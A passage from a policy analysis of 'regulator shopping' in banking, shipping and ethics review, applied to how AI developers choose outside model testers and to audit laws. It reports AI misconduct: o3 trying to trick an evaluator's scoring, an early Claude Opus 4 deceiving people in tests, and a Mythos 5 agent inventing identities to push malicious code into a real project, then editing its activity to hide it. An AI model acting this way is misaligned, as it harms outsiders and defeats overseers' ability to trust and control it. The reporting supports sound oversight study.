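Countrywide seems to have received it anyway. HousingWire reported that OTS required smaller capital reserves, and that under the old supervisors Countrywide had to record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a troubled loan. Mullin (2019) writes in *Shopping for Bank Regulators* that OTS let the company modify such loans and put off foreclosures, which made its finances look healthier than they were. In 2008, Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America to avoid failure.

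The switch probably did not cause that collapse, because Countrywide had made many of its riskiest loans before March 2007, under the supposedly stricter supervisors. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting firms pick their regulators had become "a race to the weakest supervisor", but it also found that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. Shopping can explain why a firm ended up with a lenient supervisor, but not why its previous supervisors let the risks build up.

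### A bank that left before the order arrived

Colonial Bank in Alabama is a clearer case of escape, because its supervisor was about to act. Mullin says the bank changed supervisors three times between 1997 and 2008. The OCC had rated it well until August 2007, when examiners found serious risks in its loans and management. The agency began to lower the bank's rating and draft an order to stop unsafe practices. Colonial obtained a state charter in June 2008, before the OCC had issued the order or recorded the problems in a formal examination report. Regulators closed the bank 14 months later, in one of the largest failures of the crisis.

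The OCC worked with Colonial's new supervisors during the handover, so they were informed. But Colonial still escaped the formal order. Passing on information was therefore not enough, because the finding lost its force in the handover.

The Washington Post looked for other such cases and counted at least 30 banks since 2000 that had faced federal action and moved to state supervision. ABA Journal's *Banks Avoided Federal Action by Switching to State Oversight* reports that about 240 banks moved to state supervision in that period. The number that escaped federal action could be higher than 30, because some banks may have left when they expected an order or while under confidential measures. CJR's *Solid Post Reporting on Regulation* (2009) gives the example of Commerce Bank/Harrisburg, which applied for a new charter after federal regulators ordered it to limit its dealings with companies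 owned by its officers and directors.

The Cato Institute drew the opposite lesson from the same count. It argued that regulators behave more responsibly when the firms they regulate can leave, and that insurers should have the same choice. Mullin also reports the argument that competition gives regulators a reason to keep fees down and remove pointless paperwork. That argument is much stronger for a healthy bank than for one about to receive an order from its regulator, and later reforms treated the two cases differently.

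### The limits on switching supervisors

In July 2009, a joint council of bank supervisors said that its members should not consider a bank's request to switch supervisors while serious enforcement action was pending (FFIEC, 2009). It added that a bank that did switch should keep its old rating, and that its new supervisor should make sure it carried out any corrective programme already under way.

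Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, abolishing OTS, whose powers passed to other agencies in July 2011. Section 612 also bars a bank from switching between a federal and a state charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a less formal agreement about a significant problem.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) describes an exception. The prospective supervisor must write a plan for fixing the problem, send it to the current supervisor and agree to carry it out. If the current supervisor objects within 30 days, the bank has to stay. The bank must send its current supervisor a copy of any application to convert, and that supervisor must warn the prospective one about proceedings likely to lead to an order soon.

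Whether these rules would have stopped the three banks depends largely on what the first supervisor had already done. Commerce Bank was apparently under an order, so section 612 would probably have blocked its change of charter. Colonial was not yet under an order, so the ban would not have applied, but the duty to warn would have, and under the 2009 statement supervisors were not to accept such a bank. It is unclear whether either rule would have stopped Countrywide. No order was publicly pending, and the company gave a respectable business reason. Section 612 also does not cover a move from one federal charter to another, a route that closed only when OTS was abolished.

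Banks kept switching regulators after the 2009 limits. *Small banks switching regulators to avoid new rules* (2012) reports that 35 banks had applied to switch from national to state charters since July 2011. Some experts called this regulator shopping, while the banks' owners said they wanted a regulator that understood small banks. By Mullin's count, an average of 25 banks a year moved to state charters after the crisis, and only two a year moved the other way. These totals can't show whether the limits worked, because the limits were not meant to stop healthy banks from moving. A proper test would compare how often troubled banks switched before and after 2009 and account for the much larger number of banks in trouble during the crisis.

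### Ships that change classification society

A classification society is a private organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects hulls and machinery against them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Insurers and charterers rely on its certificate, and many governments let societies carry out the safety inspections that international law requires.

Suppose a surveyor finds badly corroded steel in a ship's tank and gives the owner three months to replace it. The repair will be expensive and keep the ship out of service for weeks. The owner could instead move the ship to another classification society, whose surveyor might miss the corrosion or accept a smaller repair. People in the industry call this class hopping, and it became a common complaint in the 1980s and 1990s.

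The issue became prominent in Europe after the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. The Italian society RINA had taken over the ship's classification from the French society Bureau Veritas in 1998, and French courts later held RINA partly responsible for the spill. The change of society does not by itself show that the owner was avoiding repairs. Owners can also change societies for commercial reasons, but moving from a careful inspector to a careless one is dangerous whatever the motive.

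The main societies, which belong to the International Association of Classification Societies, have agreed on how to transfer ships between members. The old society gives the new one its records, including those of overdue surveys and required repairs. The new society inspects the ship itself and issues a full certificate only after the owner has completed anything overdue. In the example, the three-month deadline for replacing the steel would still apply after the transfer. The EU wrote a similar rule into law in 2009 for the societies its governments recognise. It requires the owner to complete overdue repairs as the old society specified, so the new society cannot attract the owner by offering a cheaper repair.

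Testers first set this common minimum standard themselves, without waiting for a regulator. However, it binds only members. Members class most of the world's merchant tonnage, but the owner of an old ship can still move it to a society outside the association. If the worst ships leave, members' records may improve without those ships becoming any safer.

Port inspections catch some of those ships. A country can send its own inspectors aboard a foreign ship in one of its ports and detain the ship until the owner repairs serious faults. European and North Atlantic maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum. The owner can't choose the inspector and usually can't choose the day. The authorities also publish how each classification society's ships perform, and a ship whose society has a poor record is likely to face more inspections, which makes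 a lenient certificate less valuable to the owner.

Detentions became much rarer in European ports during the 2000s. The inspections and the transfer agreement may have helped, but we can't tell how much from the decline alone, because owners were also scrapping old single-hulled tankers and new safety rules were taking effect. Some owners may also have moved their worst ships to routes with weaker inspections, which is another form of shopping. Port inspections are also limited in what they can detect, since an inspector who spends a few hours aboard a loaded ship cannot examine steel deep inside its tanks as a classification surveyor can in dry dock.

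### Research ethics boards and a practice nobody could count

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most trials of drugs and devices before researchers can enrol patients. Its members judge whether the risks are reasonable and whether patients will understand them. Some boards belong to universities and hospitals, while others are independent businesses that charge a fee. If a trial does not have to go through a hospital's own board, the company running it can choose among the independent ones.

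In 1998, the health department's inspector general reported hearing of a few sponsors and researchers who disliked one board's review and went to another without telling the second board about the first review. In 2002, the FDA proposed requiring sponsors and researchers to tell a board about earlier reviews, a remedy much like the later Article 53. It asked for public comments, including on how common the practice was. In 2006, it withdrew the proposal because it had too little evidence that shopping was common enough to need a rule.

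The decision was defensible on the evidence the agency had. Large trials run at many hospitals, so several boards may review the same plan for ordinary reasons, and a duty to report every review would create a lot of paperwork. Shopping may also have been rare, because boards tend to ask for changes instead of rejecting a plan, and complying is often quicker than starting again elsewhere.

But the comments could not have revealed much even if shopping was common. The first board knows that an applicant left, but not whether it abandoned the trial or took it to a second board, and the second board does not know about the first. Only the applicant knows that it went to both, and it has no reason to say so. The FDA dropped the proposed rule because it lacked records of shopping, which the rule would have produced. A small pilot of the rule, with a random sample of applications over one year,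 could have measured the problem at little cost.

In 2009, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made up a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. They sent a trial plan to three independent review boards. Two rejected it as too dangerous. The third approved it, and closed within months of the investigation becoming public.

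The GAO test shows that boards can reach opposite decisions on the same plan, and that an applicant who kept trying could get approval. It does not show that any real company had shopped among boards, and three boards are far too few to estimate how many would have approved the gel. The FDA had asked how often shopping happened, which the test could not answer. The agency did not revive its proposal in response.

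### Why the cases cannot show how common shopping is

Successful shoppers are the least likely to appear in case histories. Colonial's last switch became notorious because the bank failed. A bank that escaped an order and then recovered with the housing market would have attracted little attention, as would a shipowner whose corroded vessel reached the scrapyard without sinking. But famous failures can also make shopping look more common than it is, because after a disaster people tend to interpret any earlier change of examiner as shopping.

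Undercover tests avoid this problem because the investigator knows what the applicant wanted. They measure how examiners respond to a shopper, but not how many real applicants are shopping.

The count of bank switches comes closest to measuring how often shopping happens, but it doesn't show how common federal action was among all national banks. Thirty of the banks that moved to state charters, about one in eight, were facing federal action. If one in eight of all national banks had faced similar action, troubled banks would have been no more likely to leave than healthy ones. If only one in 50 had, the count would strongly suggest that banks switched to escape federal action. Rezende's statistical comparison is better evidence because it includes banks that stayed as well as banks that switched.

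### Three remedies and their gaps

The four industries arrived at similar remedies, although the FDA never adopted the one it proposed.

| Industry | Disclosure of earlier attempts | Limit on switching | Check the applicant does not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Manufacturers declare withdrawn and refused applications | No parallel applications | Expert panels review some high-risk implants |
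| Banks | The current supervisor warns the next one of likely orders | No change between state and federal charters under an order, with a narrow exception | The federal deposit insurer acts as a backup supervisor |
| Ships | The old society passes on its records | Overdue repairs come first | Port inspectors can detain a ship |
| Ethics boards | Proposed in 2002 and withdrawn in 2006 | None proposed | The FDA inspects boards and reviews some trials itself |

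Disclosure requirements and limits on switching are both triggered by an earlier examiner's action, so an applicant can avoid them by leaving before the examiner acts. The device and banking rules try to prevent this by also covering unfinished cases. Article 53 of the device rules applies to applications withdrawn before a refusal, and the banking rules cover orders that a supervisor is still preparing. Neither can stop an applicant from going to the most lenient examiner first and staying there.

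Disclosure also works only if the recipient acts on it. A certifier eager for business may accept a device it knows another certifier refused, and the applicant may even choose that certifier for this reason. The shipping and banking rules are stronger here because they keep the first examiner's demands in force. But they can also make mistakes harder to correct, since a shipowner told to make an unreasonable repair cannot simply get a second opinion.

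A check by an examiner the applicant can't choose is the only one of the three that can catch an applicant who started with the most lenient examiner. It works only if that outside examiner has the power to act and is willing to use it. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history even though the federal deposit insurer was its backup supervisor, alongside the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

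## The record: which AI testers received which models, 2023 to 2026

Developers often name the outside testers they worked with but seldom the ones they turned down, so the public record of access is mostly a list of tests that took place. A tester missing from the list may have lost access, never asked for it, or tested the model and published nothing.

### Access before 2026

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so by the end of that year. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians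 accused the company of breaking an international commitment.

Private evaluators published some unwelcome findings. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tried to trick the scoring of METR's tests instead of doing the task, and noted that it had relatively little time to evaluate the model. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic published that advice in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and said it had since fixed much of the problem. METR had less freedom in its report on GPT-5, which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve before publication.

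### Which testers had which models

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at hacking, so the company offers them only to approved organisations. Its Fable models are for general use and have stronger safeguards. In April 2026, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that UK AISI had found the first Mythos model substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

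| Model and release date | Known outside testers | Published findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR and Apollo Research, before release | METR reported attempts to trick its scoring |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research, on an early version | Advice against releasing that version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, before release | A report that OpenAI had to approve |
| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | CAISI, after release | A critical report on security and performance |
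| First Claude Mythos, April 2026 | UK AISI, by the week after the announcement | A large step up in cyber offence |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI, before release | Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in a later test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, to approved partners first | UK AISI, by July | Two unsanctioned actions in the same test |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No tester outside the US; American testers unclear | None from UK AISI |
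| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, before release | Success in a network attack test |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | UK AISI's access unconfirmed | None known from UK AISI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | UK AISI, by 12 October | None known from UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI, timing unclear | Success in the same network attack test |

The table probably understates CAISI's role. Five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) had agreements with CAISI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but CAISI has published little about its tests of their models. It could report freely on DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had released the weights, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test it.

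Testing "before release" can also mean a few days with the public version or several weeks with the safeguards switched off, and the published findings seldom make clear which.

### Washington's controls in the summer of 2026

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 began with an executive order on AI security, which the White House published on 2 June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order described a voluntary preview in which the US government would see the most capable models before any other trusted partner. The preview would begin 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning the preview into a licensing system. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

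Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the restrictions also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

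OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It agreed to a White House request to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". By August, both companies reportedly needed the government to approve which partners could use their strongest models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

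### UK AISI's report on Mythos 5

UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, in an exercise that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. The institute did 122 runs across seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet to measure the most they could do.

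On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and later found no evidence of real-world harm.

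The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap is less informative than it looks because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, so counting them as separate failures would exaggerate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

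The institute also blamed its own test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains only part of what happened, because an agent sometimes broke the rules even when it had correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. UK AISI said it could not yet tell how far the agent knew its targets were real, and it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

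This report was damaging, and it named a model that Anthropic had supplied voluntarily. But UK AISI could hardly have kept the episode quiet, which weakens the report as evidence of its independence. An agent in the institute's own test had targeted strangers, and the institute had to warn GitHub, which hosted the project, and the other people affected. A report on a fault known only to the institute and Anthropic would have better shown whether the institute was willing to upset a developer.

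### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The company said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

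Accounts differ on who those organisations were. Jones describes them as "US vetting organisations", which suggests testers. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the original Financial Times story, describes American organisations that had passed vetting, which suggests customers. The second reading fits Anthropic's announcement better, since its two access schemes enrol security professionals and life scientists. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI or any other American tester examined the model before release.

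In August, the UK Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models, according to Minval Politika. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute after the release. The Cabinet Office responded to questions by noting that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

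UK AISI's own account came out through Parliament. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee Byrne chairs had waited almost two months for an answer to its request for a meeting. Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1, but de Zoete told the committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to it. The letter is good evidence that the institute did not have the model, though de Zoete was relying on Anthropic for what he said about other organisations.

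On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that the official explained it by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

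The request reportedly covered models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute could presumably still use whatever any customer could buy. It stood to lose time before the launch and access to versions without safeguards. Even a short American review can leave Britain no time to test a model before launch if the developer releases it as soon as the review ends.

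The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with Britain. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

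Narayan said the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement was on the record, so it is firmer evidence than the Telegraph's report. But Google was not one of the two companies named in the original request, so testing Argon does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

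### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic may have been avoiding a critical tester, following instructions from Washington, or protecting its business from another clash with Washington. The documents do not prove any of these explanations, but the facts support some better than others.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic avoiding UK AISI, but other facts count against that explanation. Anthropic first left the institute out within weeks of the report on Mythos 5, and gave no reason. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when another bad report could have cost it money. But the restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States, and losing all of its foreign partners would have been a lot to give up to avoid one British tester. Anthropic had also admitted, before UK AISI published its report, that its own agents had broken into outside organisations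 during tests, so excluding the institute would not have kept that kind of behaviour secret.

The August report also described bad behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though much less of it, and OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release. So the report did not deter every developer it named from sharing models, though it could still have deterred the one it embarrassed most.

More evidence suggests that the US government directed Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. The June restriction had barred foreigners from the previous Mythos model, and the August arrangement reportedly gave officials a veto over the partner list for Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.1. The senior official quoted by Politico said it was standing policy for American review to come first. Some officials in Whitehall suspected that Washington had asked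 Anthropic to hold the model back, but Minval Politika describes the suspicion as unconfirmed. LBC states as fact that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold the model. But the request did not become public until three weeks after the release, and no published document shows that officials had made it by 1 September.

UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra by the time OpenAI released it, two days after Mythos 5.1. This could still be consistent with the policy, which was about the order of testing, because the US may have finished reviewing Astra in time for Britain to see it. If so, the two companies could have been following the same rule with different results. The dates of the American reviews would show whether this happened, but neither the companies nor the White House has published them.

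Commercial caution would explain the same behaviour without any instruction. In June, Anthropic had lost the use of its best models for almost three weeks. A member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief. After that, and with a share offering approaching, Anthropic might have kept a new model inside the country until officials told it otherwise. Nobody at Anthropic has confirmed this motive. The two explanations differ only in whether an official asked before the release, which a dated email could show.

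If Washington had been the only obstacle, UK AISI should have received Mythos 5.1 soon after the October reversal. But Narayan named only a Google model, and the institute's December results covered only OpenAI's. Narayan did not list every model under test, so the absence of Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence against direction.

On balance, pressure from the American government, or fear of it, explains the episode better than a wish to avoid a critical tester. It explains why all foreigners were excluded, and it matches what officials were demanding of both companies that summer. Both motives could have played a part, since a company that wants to avoid a critical tester has little reason to argue with a government that wants to keep that tester away.

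Either way, UK AISI depended on Washington as well as on developers. When Anthropic left the institute out on 1 September, it still had OpenAI's newest model, so dealing with several developers gave it some protection. But the White House could ask several American developers to hold back at the same time. In Emerson's terms, the institute's alternatives were worth much less than they had seemed, because one government could close off most of them.

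### UK AISI's tests after the dispute

On 1 December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and planted no weaknesses in it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the two newer models had carried out original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

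The results are limited because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that another set-up error let the models start further inside the network than intended. Such errors are a problem for a tester that relies on developers' goodwill, because they give a developer that dislikes its findings a respectable reason to choose another tester. UK AISI disclosed this error in its report, and this time it had kept the agents off the internet.

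An institute with a good budget can pay to build and run a test like this, but it cannot buy access to the model, which has to come from the developer. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 successful runs together probably cost less than $10,000. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

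OpenAI therefore kept cooperating with UK AISI after the August report, but it is less clear how early it provided GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version came out about two weeks before the results, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, but this does not establish whether testing began before or after the release. The institute plans to run models from other companies on the same range. If Anthropic provides a Mythos model for these tests, the break in September will look more like a temporary effect of American policy.

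### Signs of independence

UK AISI has published two alarming reports on models whose developers it relies on. The August report is better evidence of UK AISI's independence, because it described deception by an agent running on Anthropic's model, a finding with no commercial appeal. The December report found that OpenAI's models were extremely capable, which worries governments but can also impress customers. OpenAI could respond that its public version had stricter limits and that anyone wanting the cyber functions had to pass a separate check.

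METR has also criticised Anthropic, a company that works with it. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of one report but agreed that the risk was low. A tester trying to please Anthropic could have left out the criticism. However, the agreement may have mattered more to the company, because a reader deciding whether to worry would look first at the overall conclusion. An honest evaluator would also criticise the method and accept the result if the reasoning was poor but the conclusion was right. METR's response is therefore consistent with independence but does not prove it.

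All of this evidence comes from published criticism, which shows that UK AISI and METR do not always stay silent to protect their access. It cannot show how often either has held back, because a finding dropped for that reason would leave no report to count.

### Money, credits and careers

In October 2026, the British government promised UK AISI an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost twice the £66 million a year the institute had reported, although the new money may be spread over several years. Public money makes it easier for the institute to refuse help from developers and to keep experienced staff. The pledge came less than two weeks after the reported reversal, and could not have prevented the loss of Mythos 5.1 because that loss had nothing to do with the institute's budget.

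The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pledged up to €200 million in credits for using their models. Other reports give the same figures for the public funding in pounds, so the credits are probably worth up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution. The credits will likely cost the companies less, since extra use of a model usually costs its developer less than the list price.

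These credits go to the Biosecurity Lab, which watches for disease and does not judge the companies' models, so they are not payments to a tester. They are linked to UK AISI only indirectly, because the lab and the institute belong to the same government's AI programme and Narayan speaks for both. If UK AISI wanted to publish a harsh report on Anthropic shortly before the company renewed its credits, a minister would have a reason to prefer a gentler report, even if nobody at Anthropic had asked for one. No evidence shows that this has happened. The risk would be smaller if the companies committed to several years of credits in advance, because they would then have less to withhold.

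The small group of people who run British AI policy also overlaps closely with the companies that UK AISI tests. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, leads international affairs at Anthropic and chairs ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In September, Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government what assessment of conflicts of interest it had made before letting him hold both posts, and how it would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains. Her questions were about ARIA, and there is no sign that Clifford has influenced UK AISI's tests.

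### No documented move to a softer tester

The public record of these releases contains no case of a developer moving a model from one tester to a more lenient one. Mythos 5.1 comes closest, since UK AISI, whose recent report was critical, lost access while American organisations got the model. But this is hard to call shopping, because it is unclear whether any American tester replaced UK AISI, nobody has shown that CAISI is more lenient, and the US government may have made the choice. If Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to no outside tester, it skipped outside testing rather than choosing a more lenient tester.

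The lack of a documented case of developers shopping among testers is limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because requests for tests are not public. A developer usually approaches a tester in private and may ask it to sign a confidentiality agreement before describing the model. If they cannot agree on time or access, neither has to disclose the talks. Another tester may then examine the model without knowing about the first, and the developer's system card can truthfully name only the second tester. Only the developer knows about both, as with medical researchers who approached more than one ethics board.

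The absence of known cases does little to prove that developers haven't secretly moved models to softer testers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had done so five times since 2023, and each move had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that all five would still be secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a 50% chance of each becoming public, it would be only 3%. The true figure is unknown, but Mythos 5.1 suggests that it depends heavily on the model. That omission came out because Mythos was already famous, Anthropic announced the restriction itself, and British officials were worried enough to talk to the Financial Times. A developer that dropped a small private evaluator before releasing a less prominent model would attract far less attention.

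## Agreements and laws: who picks the AI tester and who sees the result

Contracts and laws can expose a developer that moves a model from a strict tester to a lenient one, or take the choice of tester away from it. Five questions help to compare them:

- Who selects the tester?
- Who pays it?
- Can the developer stop the test or replace the tester?
- Must anyone disclose earlier or unfavourable results?
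- Who receives the report?

Most of the agreements, laws and bills written so far concern the report and leave the developer free to select the tester.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement did not name those partners, but they were presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed with the institute in 2024.

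The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part. Taxpayers fund the work. But developers decide whether to sign, and the announcement mentions no penalty for leaving and no duty to tell CAISI what other testers found. It describes product improvements that result from the testing as voluntary.

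The agreements do restrict shopping among federal agencies. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, so a developer would find it harder to play one agency off against another the way banks could with their supervisors. But a developer on good terms with CAISI also has less reason to deal with any stricter agency.

The White House finished a separate framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary for developers and met the deadline set by the executive order of 2 June. Its text was still secret in September, so outsiders could not tell what a developer may refuse, who sees the results, or how demanding a test was when a developer claimed to have passed it.

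Officials can influence a developer's choice of tester even when they have no legal power over it. For example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Developers can therefore have less freedom under a voluntary arrangement than its text suggests, but this does not necessarily make testing stricter.

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. If each company hires its own auditor, the accord will give it no reason to prefer a strict one.

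Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside a developer), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of seeing it for a few days before release. They would also be more likely to hear about another tester's bad result, which would make selective disclosure harder. But they would depend on the developer for building passes and computer accounts as well as access to the model. How much the pledges restrict shopping among testers will depend on who can appoint and remove the evaluators, and whether the evaluators can publish without permission.

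### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

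The developer selects the auditor, and presumably pays it. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models and follow accepted auditing standards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have an audit or publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

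The duty to publish prevents a developer from hiding a completed audit, but it may not cover an unfinished one. For example, an auditor might start work in January and warn in September that its report will describe serious breaches. The developer could then end the contract, hire a second auditor and publish the second report in December. Levi and colleagues describe no limit on replacing an auditor and no duty to disclose an earlier one. If the developer never received the first report, it would seem to have nothing from that audit to publish.

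Before the law applies, a developer could also learn how strict an auditor is. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit so that companies can find and fix problems early, but a developer that tried two auditors in 2027 could hire the more lenient one in 2028.

Besides the annual audit, the law requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. This makes it easier to see when a developer has skipped outside testing. The disclosure might omit an evaluator that the developer approached but never used, since that evaluator was not involved in the assessment.

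Even a strict auditor may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. The developer decides in that framework which capabilities count as too dangerous. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass a strict audit without shopping for a lenient auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement may explain both why a fairly demanding law passed and why developers kept their choice of auditor. The audits don't start until 2028, partly because few people can do them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves roughly a year and a half to build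 the expertise.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

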